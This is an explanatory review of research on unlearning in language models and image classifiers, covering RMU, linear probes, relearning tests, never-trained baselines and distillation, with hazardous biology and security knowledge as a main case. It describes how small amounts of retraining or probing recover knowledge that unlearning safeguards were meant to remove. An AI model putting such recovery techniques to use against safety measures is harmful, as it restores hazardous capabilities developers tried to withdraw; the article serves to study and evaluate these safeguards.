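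That comparison comes from a single run, and relearning speed is an imperfect measure of how much knowledge remains. Relearning started to take longer while the probe still scored close to 100%, because the model first had to undo its strong tendency to avoid the deleted rules. The bilingual model relearned French almost immediately after up to 100 steps of training on English. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed almost as long to learn French as a model trained only on English.

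The same kind of probe could test the altered model that no longer gives Marie Curie's country of birth. A researcher could train the probe on scientists whose countries the model still gives, including some from Poland, and test it on those whose countries it no longer gives, so the probe could not have learned Curie's country from its training examples. But real names, unlike random pairs of symbols, can hint at a country. A Polish surname can point to Poland even in a model that has never encountered the person, so the researcher would still need to run the same probe on a model that had never learned the facts.

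## Language models made to unlearn hazardous facts: a negative probe result overturned

Developers sometimes find that a language model has learned a copyrighted book, a private address or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Training a new model without that text would usually cost too much, so they may instead use unlearning, which means altering the trained model's weights to try to remove particular knowledge. The model's answers are poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, because its activations may still encode an answer that it doesn't give. Researchers therefore turned to probes.

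### Probes that found what the answers hid

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2, an open model from Meta, forget Harry Potter. They fine-tuned it on Harry Potter text in which they had replaced names and details from the books with generic ones. They used GPT-4 to score how much familiarity with the books the model's writing showed, and the altered model scored 77% lower than the original. Given a sentence in which Ron miscasts a spell, the original model wrote that Hermione shrank, while the altered model wrote that a portal opened in the living room.

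In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that this measure favored the method, because a model could score low just by avoiding the books' vocabulary. They used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions. The altered model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only a little worse when choosing between two options.

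They also trained a linear probe on the residual stream at each layer, using the last token of the two-option questions. On easy questions, the probes found the right answer as often in the altered model as in the original, and more often than the original model answered correctly. On hard questions, where the wrong option was more plausible, the probes did slightly worse on the altered model. Some of the success on easy questions may not depend on knowledge of Harry Potter, since a probe can learn to reject implausible options. But the altered model had kept most of what these probes could read from the original.

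*Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 paper on models that write code, found the same pattern. When the makers of a software library retire a function, a model trained on old code keeps suggesting it. The paper applied four common unlearning methods to models with about 7 billion parameters. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes could distinguish retired usage from current usage as well as they could in the original model. Retired and current calls also look different as text, so a probe might succeed without using anything the model remembers about them. But a small amount of further training made the models suggest the retired functions again, in two model families and for two libraries.

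Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical account of how activations can carry an answer that the output does not reveal. A model's output layer computes

scores = Wr + b

where r is the final activation vector and there is one score for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose r moves along a direction v when the answer changes, and Wv is the same number for every token. Every score then rises by the same amount, which softmax cancels out when it turns the scores into probabilities. If "1948" scores 2 and "1949" scores 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, and they are still 73% and 27% if the scores become 7 and 6. The output reveals nothing about the position along v, but a probe on r could read it easily.

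The theorem shows only that unlearning could hide an answer this way. But with Harry Potter and the retired functions, probes did find information that was missing from the models' answers. So it was reasonable to think that if a probe failed too, the unlearning had done more than change the model's answers.

### RMU pushes activations towards a random vector

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. Experts removed sensitive material before publication. The paper also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains on the model's activations rather than its answers.

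RMU begins by drawing a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed throughout training. At a chosen early layer, it measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a multiple of that vector:

L(forget) = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) is the altered model's activation at token t, c sets the length of the target vector, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. A second term uses harmless text from Wikipedia:

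L(retain) = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where h₀(t) is the original model's activation at the same token. Training minimises L(forget) + α·L(retain), with α setting the balance. The first term pushes every token of hazardous text towards the same point, whatever the token means. The second keeps activations on other text where they were.

Li and colleagues applied this loss at layer 7 of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and changed weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7. Their experiments suggested that unusually large activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process.

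| Questions put to Zephyr | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Virology, within general knowledge | 52.4% | 25.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on each. The last row shows an unwanted effect, since the aim was to keep the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. RMU seems to have blocked whatever resembled the hazardous text instead of picking out particular facts.

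### Linear probes near chance at every layer

Li and colleagues recognized that an unlearned model might still hold knowledge it did not reveal, so they trained linear probes on every layer, in models of two sizes, to choose among the four options. They used half of the questions for training and half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does not "merely mask or hide the information superficially".

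Li and colleagues were more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They also found that further training could restore accuracy on the security questions. They designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private, and said it does not protect a model whose weights are public.

The small training set is one reason to doubt the probe result. A probe had about 640 of the 1,273 biology questions to train on, while each activation vector in Zephyr has 4,096 numbers. With so few examples, a probe can fit accidental patterns and miss a weak signal. The size of the test set, also about 640 questions, was less of a problem, because random guessing would usually score within 3.4 percentage points of 25%.

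Running the same probes on the original models would be a positive control, showing whether 640 questions were enough, but Li and colleagues describe probes only on the unlearned models. The original model's accuracy partly fills this gap. Its answer is whichever of A, B, C and D gets the highest score from the output layer, which is linear apart from a rescaling step. A linear readout of the original's last layer therefore gets 63.7% of the biology questions right. A probe would probably find such a strong signal with 640 examples, though only running it could confirm this. The small sample is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the probes failed on the unlearned models, at least near the end of the network.

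A more serious problem is that the probe had to predict the letter of the right answer. The letter A marks the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the next, so a probe can't learn biology from its training questions and apply it to new ones. It can only detect which option the model has picked as right. If RMU scrambles the question at layer 7, the later layers may never pick one. Before layer 5 the activations are unchanged, but a model has probably not compared the options by then. The probe could fail at every layer even if the weights still held the facts.

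### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a definition that concerns weights and not activations. Let θ stand for the weights after ordinary training, U for the unlearning procedure, and Y for the answer to a question. The procedure has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

that is, if the mutual information between the altered weights and the answer is zero.

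Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. The thought experiment trains the same model in many alternative histories, where the correct year is 1948 in half of them and 1949 in the rest. After unlearning, someone receives the weights from one of these histories and has to bet on the year. The procedure has removed the fact only if no way of studying the weights lets that person win more than half the time.

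This standard is slightly stricter than asking whether anyone could recover the fact in practice, because information encrypted too strongly for any feasible computation to decrypt would still count. It also applies only to questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can tell that it wasn't founded in the Middle Ages, so a model could rule out that date even after losing every sentence about the founding.

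Under this definition, a model that has learned to avoid the right answer hasn't lost it. One method Deeb and Roger tested trains a model on every wrong option for a question. If the options for the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, the method trains the model on all but 1975. Anyone who could detect which year the training left out would know the answer.

Nobody can measure this mutual information directly, because that would mean retraining a large model in every alternative history. Deeb and Roger therefore looked for a practical test that would reveal a fact if it was still in the weights.

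### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

A simple test is to train the altered model a little and see whether the knowledge returns. Lynch and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter model. After they trained it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, its familiarity score was close to the original model's. But those sentences contain names and events from the books, so the training may have taught the model some of what it then appeared to remember.

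Deeb and Roger avoided this by testing facts that the retraining did not include. One of their datasets, Years, lists major twentieth-century events and when they happened.

1. Divide 785 facts at random into a set T of 628 and a set V of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all 785, written as ordinary sentences.
3. Retrain the altered model on T, now written as multiple-choice questions with the right answers.
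4. Test it on V, which it has not seen since the unlearning.

For example, the model might relearn that Juan Carlos became king in 1975 and then be asked when Pac-Man came out. If it answers 1980, the date probably came from its weights, because the fact about Juan Carlos doesn't indicate when Pac-Man came out.

To allow for whatever retraining does to any model, they also retrained the original model on T and compared the two:

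recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining)

They mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference. Gradient difference minimises −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where L measures how badly the model predicts the text. The minus sign means that training worsens the model's predictions of the text it should forget. For each method, they chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

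For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Retraining still restored much of the Years data even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, so the need to preserve the model's other knowledge does not fully explain why the methods failed.

The recovery rate makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right. Suppose the original model scored 80% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of 70.4%, which is about 83% of the way from the 25% expected by guessing to the original's 80%. The conclusion that most of the facts had stayed in the weights still holds.

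### Why retraining is not just reteaching

Deeb and Roger used invented people with randomly drawn birth years to test whether retraining itself teaches the missing facts. Knowing that Aidan Li was born in 1965 doesn't help a model work out when Alla Nelles was born. They took a model that had never learned any of these birth years, retrained it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, which happens to match RMU's biology score. Guessing would give 25%, and taking the best of many runs adds a few points by luck. So retraining on T could teach the model how to answer this kind of question, but not the birth years in V.

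A second result counts against the explanation that retraining taught the facts again. In models that were first taught the birthdays and then put through gradient difference or the wrong-answer method, the recovery rate was below 35%. If retraining on T could teach V, it should have done so here. RMU's recovery rate on the same birthdays was still high.

Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove because the model had learned them late, in a short round of fine-tuning that changed it only superficially. They advise against judging unlearning methods by facts added this way, since the methods may look more effective than they would on ordinary knowledge. The result may also be fragile, because retraining did recover the information in an earlier version of the dataset, where a few names appeared twice with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger do not explain why a few duplicates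 should matter so much.

They also ran what amounts to a positive control for the relearning test. They taught a model new birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze that half and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The model had kept 82% accuracy on other people's birthdays, so the suppression was selective, and retraining still recovered most of the suppressed birthdays.

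It is less certain that the real facts are independent of one another. A language model trained on no text about the twentieth century would be a poor comparison for Years, so the experiment with birthdays has to serve as the comparison instead. Some real facts can also be worked out from others. Juan Carlos became king two days after Franco died, so a model that retained the date of Franco's death could deduce the year of the accession even if unlearning had erased every direct trace of that year. Retraining might make the model better at such deductions. This objection matters little to a developer, because the answer would still be recoverable from the weights, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the model stored that particular fact.

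Like a probe, the relearning test is more informative when it recovers facts than when it doesn't. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering the facts in T might not uncover those in V. Accuracy on V would then stay low after retraining, as if the facts had been removed, even though the model still contained them.

### How noise can block a readout of intact weights

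Deeb and Roger also restored most of the accuracy lost in the RMU model that Li and colleagues released, although direct readout had stayed near chance.

The form of RMU's loss may explain how both results can be true. If training had reduced L(forget) to zero, every token of hazardous text would have the activation c·u at layer 7. Two passages of the same length with different meanings would then have identical activations from that layer onwards, and no probe there, linear or not, could tell them apart. But training left the weights before layer 5 and after layer 7 unchanged, so anything stored in them would remain, even if the model could no longer retrieve the right fact for a given passage.

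In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and the random vector acts more like loud noise. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. Suppose the numbers (3, 4), with a length of 5, identify a question. If training adds 100 in a third direction, the vector becomes (3, 4, 100), and rescaling it to length 5 gives roughly (0.15, 0.2, 5). The part that identifies the question is now a twentieth of its former size. That may be too faint for later layers to use, and a probe trained on a few hundred examples might also miss it.

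Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the activations of RMU models still carry some of the content the models were meant to unlearn. To build their probe, they copy the model's output layer and retrain the copy to write out answers from an earlier layer's activations. They train it on some of the questions about the unlearned content and test it on others. On RMU models, the probe recovered information that the four-option linear probes had missed.

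The retrained probe is an output layer, which is linear, so the different result need not have come from switching to a non-linear probe. The retrained probe produces an answer in words instead of a letter, and each word goes back into the model as input for the next. It also has far more adjustable parameters than a four-option probe, which makes it harder to tell how much of the answer came from the probe itself.

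One of their examples, which uses other unlearning methods, also shows how easy it can be to guess the answer to a test question. The models had to give the year in which the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. One model answered 2004, while a probe on one of its late layers produced the correct year, 2005. But the couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that remembered this could infer the year of the party.

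If this probe is right about RMU, some facts were present in the activations, but a linear probe for a letter could not recover them. If the noise did wipe out the content at some tokens, those facts were stored but not represented where probed. Both could be true of the same model, for different questions or layers, and the facts would not count as removed in either case.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a simpler kind of block in a small artificial network. A unit adds a number called a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies ReLU, which changes negative totals to zero. Suppose the weighted sum is 3 when a feature is present and 1 when it is absent. With a bias of 0, the unit outputs 3 and 1. With a bias of −5, it outputs zero both times, though the weighted sums still differ. In the paper's experiments, restoring one bias partly exposed the suppressed feature. The paper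 leaves open whether unlearning in language models works this way.

### Why the facts come back together

RMU pushes all hazardous text towards one vector, so retraining that reverses the push for the facts in T is likely to reverse it for those in V. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar explanation that would cover other methods. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on text that a model was meant to forget, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation in its activations.

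Unlearning mostly changed activations along those few dominant directions, and retraining reversed the changes there most easily, often by more than 90%. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction k:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear, so it is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting how a particular model will behave.

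Many facts share the dominant directions, which would explain why retraining on facts about Juan Carlos also helps with facts about Pac-Man. A method that changes only those directions makes the facts hard to retrieve but barely changes the less prominent details that distinguish one fact from another.

### Newer methods on the relearning test

Xiao and colleagues used this idea to design an unlearning method that subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training acts mainly on the weaker ones. They tested it on security questions using Deeb and Roger's procedure. The original model answered 57.6% of the questions correctly. The second column gives accuracy after unlearning, and the third gives accuracy after retraining on the other facts.

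| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, weaker directions | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered updates, weaker directions | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking trains the small networks within each layer to give outputs at right angles to their old ones. Filtered updates, a technique from earlier researchers, remove the dominant directions from each training step. Xiao and colleagues' idea did little when added to RMU alone. When it was combined with the other two techniques, accuracy after retraining was only 6.6 points above chance, and the model's general knowledge score fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%.

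This is a large improvement on RMU, but low accuracy after retraining is another negative result. Xiao and colleagues' own formula implies that changes along weak directions are slow to reverse, so the low accuracy may reflect slow recovery rather than removal. They answer that longer retraining would not help much, because the training signals along those directions tend to cancel out across examples. That argument applies only to this kind of retraining and does not rule out recovering the facts in other ways.

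Other results depend on how hard the researchers tried to recover the knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained models after several well-known unlearning methods and tested them on biology questions left out of the retraining. Some methods delayed recovery under gentle retraining settings, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of settings. Unlike Deeb and Roger, they did not report filtering out questions that shared information, so some of the gain may have come from teaching the models the facts again.

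*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports better resistance to retraining on a smaller test. It added a new technique to a standard unlearning method, and both versions began at about 26% accuracy on biology questions. After three passes through the retraining data, the standard version rose to 51% while the new one stayed at 26%. With 60 retraining examples, the standard version reached 63%, and the new one began to recover, reaching 36%. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts, more than ten times as many.

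*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text. Retraining on a fifth of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%. This paper too found that retraining on a larger share of the data brought back more knowledge.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, meaning the model stops giving the answers but the knowledge may remain in its parameters.

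During training, Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method repeatedly fits probes at several layers to recover the forgotten answers, then alters the model so that those probes fail. A failed probe is much less informative after this training, because the training selected for that result. Retraining is a more independent check, and it showed only a modest gain in removing knowledge of the content. On a set of news articles, the model's knowledge score after retraining was 19% lower than with an earlier method designed to resist relearning, while its score for reproducing the text word for word was 61% lower.

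## Models that never learned the facts: what real absence looks like

Researchers usually compare an unlearned language model's score with random guessing, which gets 25% on four-option questions. But a model that never learned the facts would often score higher than that, which makes the comparison unfair. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr scored 31.2% on these questions, worse than someone who knew no biology but always picked the longest option.

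A better comparison is the never-trained baseline, which is how a model trained without the facts scores on the same test. Training a second large language model for this is expensive, so the most detailed comparisons come from small image classifiers.

### A classifier trained without aeroplanes

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on all ten classes and another on every class except aeroplanes, so the second network never labels anything an aeroplane. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on the layer just before the output, using labelled photographs from all ten classes. The probe identified 98.2% of the aeroplanes from the first network's activations and 45.1% from the second's. Random guessing would identify 10%.

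The second network did better than 10% because, as in the earlier example of penguins, the probe could use features learned for other classes. Suppose a network trained on birds and trucks has learned one number that is 1 for anything with wings and another that is 1 for anything made of metal. A bird is then at (1, 0), a truck at (0, 1) and a frog at (0, 0). An aeroplane is at (1, 1), even though the network has never trained on one. A linear probe that adds the two numbers and outputs "aeroplane" when the sum exceeds 1.5 separates the aeroplane from the other three. The network provides the two features, and the probe learns from its own labels that having both means an aeroplane.

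Real features are less tidy, and the probe missed more than half of the aeroplanes. Yong and colleagues also started both networks from weights already trained on photographs in 100 other classes, which gave them a head start. But an auditor who took 10% as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the second network had learned to recognise aeroplanes.

### Seven attempts to unlearn aeroplanes

Yong and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods to the network trained on all ten classes and ran the same probe on each result.

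| Network | Aeroplanes, own answers | Aeroplanes, probe | Other classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0.0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
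| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The original and retrained networks give the two ends of a scale on which to place the others:

share kept = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

POUR-P kept 72% of the original network's lead over the retrained one, Amnesiac kept 56%, and SSD and POUR-D kept 47% each, although all four had almost entirely stopped identifying aeroplanes in their answers.

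Boundary Shrink and UNSIR came closer to the retrained score, but only by damaging the rest of the network. UNSIR trains on noise designed to cause errors on the unwanted class and then tries to repair the damage. Afterwards, the probe recognised only 23.9% of the photographs in the other nine classes. A badly damaged network would fail a probe on every class, so a low score on aeroplanes is weak evidence of forgetting unless the score on the other classes has stayed high.

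SCRUB trains the network to give different outputs from the original on aeroplanes and similar outputs on everything else. It matched the retrained network on all three measures, but Yong and colleagues consider linear probing insufficient because other tests distinguished SCRUB from retraining. They trained ten networks without aeroplanes from different random starts and compared their activations using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On aeroplanes, pairs of retrained networks scored about 0.80. The SCRUB network's average similarity to them was 0.52, lower even than the original network's 0.58. SCRUB also failed to suppress the unwanted class in a larger network on a harder dataset, which still recognised 67.8% of that class's photographs.

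The low similarity shows that SCRUB did not reproduce the effect of retraining. It is weaker evidence that the network retains information about aeroplanes, since two networks could represent these photographs differently even if neither had learned the class.

A relearning test bears more directly on memory. Yong and colleagues trained the networks on five aeroplane photographs and counted the passes through the data until each network recognised at least 90% of test aeroplanes. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes. The SSD networks needed 25 to 35, and the POUR-D networks needed 15 or 16 in the two of three runs that succeeded. Both groups also kept more of their accuracy on the other classes than the retrained networks did, so they probably retained something useful for recognising aeroplanes.

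SCRUB needed only four or five passes, but by then it got every photograph from the other classes wrong. A network that called everything an aeroplane would score the same way, so SCRUB's speed is weak evidence about what it remembered. Amnesiac never reached 90% in three runs, although the probe had recognised three quarters of the aeroplanes from its activations. The probe and the relearning test may disagree because the probe could learn from 5,000 labelled aeroplanes, while the relearning test used five.

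### When near-original accuracy is no sign of memory

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, report that linear probes recover near-original accuracy from several image classifiers that seem to have forgotten a class. They trace this to the output layer. In a well-trained classifier, the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the output layer's weights for that class point towards that average. After unlearning, the weights for the forgotten class no longer point that way, but the activations for its images often still cluster together. Gao and colleagues also showed that changing the output layer alone can bring a network's accuracy on a class close to zero. This leaves the activations unchanged, so a new probe classifies them as accurately as before.

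They too ran the probes on networks retrained without the classes in question. The table gives probe accuracy on the missing or forgotten classes. The random-label method trains the network on the unwanted photographs with random labels.

| Classes to forget | Original | Retrained | Random-label | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 74.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% | 90.3% | 78.2% |
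| 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% | 79.0% | 72.4% |
| 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 66.9% |
| 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.8% | 56.9% |

When one of 100 classes was removed, the probe identified that class more accurately from the network that had never trained on it than from the original. Both unlearned networks in the table scored below the retrained one, so their near-original accuracy is no evidence that they retain information about the class. The test set has only 100 photographs per class, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The probe may also have labeled too many photographs as the missing class, which would barely lower its accuracy on the other 99.

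The evidence of memory is much stronger when more classes are missing. The retrained network then has fewer features that happen to suit them, and the probe has to tell the missing classes from one another as well as from the rest. When 20 of 200 classes were missing, both unlearned networks scored more than 26 points higher than the retrained one.

The first row is for CIFAR-10, which Yong and colleagues also used, but its retrained network scores 77.4%, compared with 45.1% in their study. Differences in the networks or in how long the researchers trained their probes could explain this. SCRUB scored within three points of the retrained network in both studies, although its two scores are almost 29 points apart. Comparing Gao and colleagues' 74.8% for SCRUB with Yong and colleagues' 45.1% baseline would suggest that the network still remembered much of what it was meant to forget, but the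 correct baseline of 77.4% doesn't support that. A never-trained baseline is therefore useful only for the probe, data and type of network that produced it.

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared linear with non-linear probes in this way. Two parties each hold half of every image and pass activations to a third party that holds the labels, so the activations are exposed even if the final answers are not. The probes only classified whether an image belonged to the forgotten class, so their scores are not comparable with those above. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe scored 83.3% on the retrained network and 88.1% after Boundary Unlearning, a method that moves the borders between classes. A small non-linear probe scored 86.7% and 87.1%. The gap between the two networks was therefore 4.8 points with the linear probe and 0.4 with the non-linear one.

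The non-linear probe shrank the lead from 16.6 points to 11.8 on chest X-rays, which is still good evidence that information about the forgotten class remained. It widened the lead on two other datasets. Changing the probe can change both scores, so using a linear probe on one network and a non-linear probe on the other could create a difference or hide one.

Yu and colleagues also tried to detect whether a network had trained on particular photographs that it was later meant to forget. The probe scored about 50%, or chance, on every network, including those retrained without them. The unlearned networks matched this never-trained baseline, but so did networks that had only been trained further on the remaining photographs. The match would be evidence of forgetting only if the same probe could detect the photographs in the original network.

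### Language models trained on filtered text

O'Brien and colleagues provide something close to a baseline for language models that never learned the facts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary text and some on text with most of the material related to biological threats removed.

The filter used key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents chosen for their relevance to biological threats. The stronger version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, removing 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a trained classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and restore those that seemed harmless. Some relevant text probably got through, and much harmless biology was lost, so the filtered models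 only approximate models that never learned these facts but learned everything else.

O'Brien and colleagues discarded the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, to reduce the advantage of tricks such as choosing the longest answer. They also made a version of the test in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing the model the other options, and took the most probable answer as its choice. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version.

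When the answer options were shown together, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one but better than models treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Some of the filtered models' advantage could come from knowledge that the filter missed. But a model that scores lower than one that never read the material may have lost the ability to handle the questions, rather than forgotten the material more thoroughly.

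Putting the information in the prompt helps to distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one that can't process the subject. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could still understand and use facts they had not learned. Models trained with circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt. This suggests that they failed without the abstract at least partly because they could not process the subject, which leaves open whether they still stored the facts.

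### How long the filtered models resisted retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the blocked terms. The filtered models resisted this training for the whole test, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, so the test doesn't show how much training it would take for the knowledge to appear. Earlier researchers had needed only a few hundred steps to undo most safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of training, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

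This differs from Deeb and Roger's relearning test, in which they retrained a model on some facts and tested it on others. Here, documents about biological threats may contain the answers to the questions, so a filtered model should learn them eventually. The relevant comparison is with a model whose knowledge has only been suppressed, which has much less to learn.

A second experiment avoids most of this difficulty because O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches little or nothing about the questions. The filtered models did not improve, but models that had gone through circuit breaking quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge, so it must have stayed in their weights.

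Multiple-choice scores were still an imperfect measure of what the filtered models knew. In another attack, the researchers altered the models' activations to improve their answers to 32 other questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but it did not work when each answer was scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack brought out general tricks for choosing between options.

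They leave open what ignorance looks like inside a model, but they have released the filtered and unfiltered models. A researcher could run the four-option probes that Li and colleagues used after RMU on both. If the probes succeeded on the unfiltered model and failed on the filtered one, the researcher would have a positive control and a baseline that never learned the facts.

### The same answers from different weights

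A model can give nearly the same answers as a never-trained one and still store what it learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with language models of 100 million parameters. One learned from equal amounts of English and Korean, and another learned from the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages. Training minimised the KL divergence, which for each next token is

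Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the English-only model gives to token x, q(x) is the probability that the copying model gives to it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero only when both models give every token the same probability, and in the experiment it fell almost to zero.

The bilingual model now knew no more Korean than the English-only one, judging by its predictions. But when Lee and colleagues trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the difference must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept. The same happened with models that were supposed to have lost multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

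Distillation trains one model to copy another's predictions. A developer who wants to remove knowledge usually doesn't have a model that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues first applied unlearning to a model and then distilled that model into a fresh one. The fresh model learns only from the predictions, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that the old weights store but the predictions don't reveal. With each of three unlearning methods, including RMU, the fresh model relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than the unlearned model did. In some cases it was almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

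The result depends on how well the first step worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and the fresh copy of the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

Starting again from random weights costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

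new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × noise

The weights do not change when α is 0, and the model starts from random weights when α and β are both 1. Larger values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data, using 60 to 80% as much compute.

The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. On Gemma 2, an open 2-billion-parameter model, the method slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered the general knowledge score by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. Korean and multiplication are also broad skills, so a single fact such as a birthplace might behave differently.

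### What would support "removed"

These experiments suggest that before calling a fact removed, a researcher would need to find that the altered model scores like a never-trained one on questions, on probes and in relearning, and that the original model does clearly better on each test. The bilingual model that still stored Korean would have passed if tested only with questions. SCRUB would have passed if tested only with a probe, and Amnesiac if tested only by relearning.

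The altered model should also do as well as before on other material and be able to use the missing fact when the prompt supplies it. Its scores should be neither much higher nor much lower than those of models never trained on the fact, because a lower score can come from damage or from learning to avoid the right answer. Several of these comparison models are better than one, since models trained from different random starts vary. A match on every test would be far better evidence that the fact is gone than a single failed probe, though the fact could still be stored in a way that none of the tests could reach.

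For most large models, the main obstacle to this test is the cost of retraining. Yong and colleagues retrained their ten networks using less than one hour of GPU time in total. O'Brien and colleagues had to train models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and even those were weaker than other open models of that size. The developer of a frontier model would have to repeat its main training run for each body of knowledge it wanted to test, and do so several times to measure the variation between runs. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too expensive and present their method as a tool for research and auditing.

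Some substitutes for retraining the whole model without the facts take less compute. If the model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning, its developer can go back to the version before that round and repeat the round without them. But Deeb and Roger warned that a good result on facts learned this late might not carry over to facts learned earlier. A developer could also train two small models, one with the facts and one without, though nobody knows how well their baseline would predict the baseline for a much larger model, which can infer more from the information that remains.

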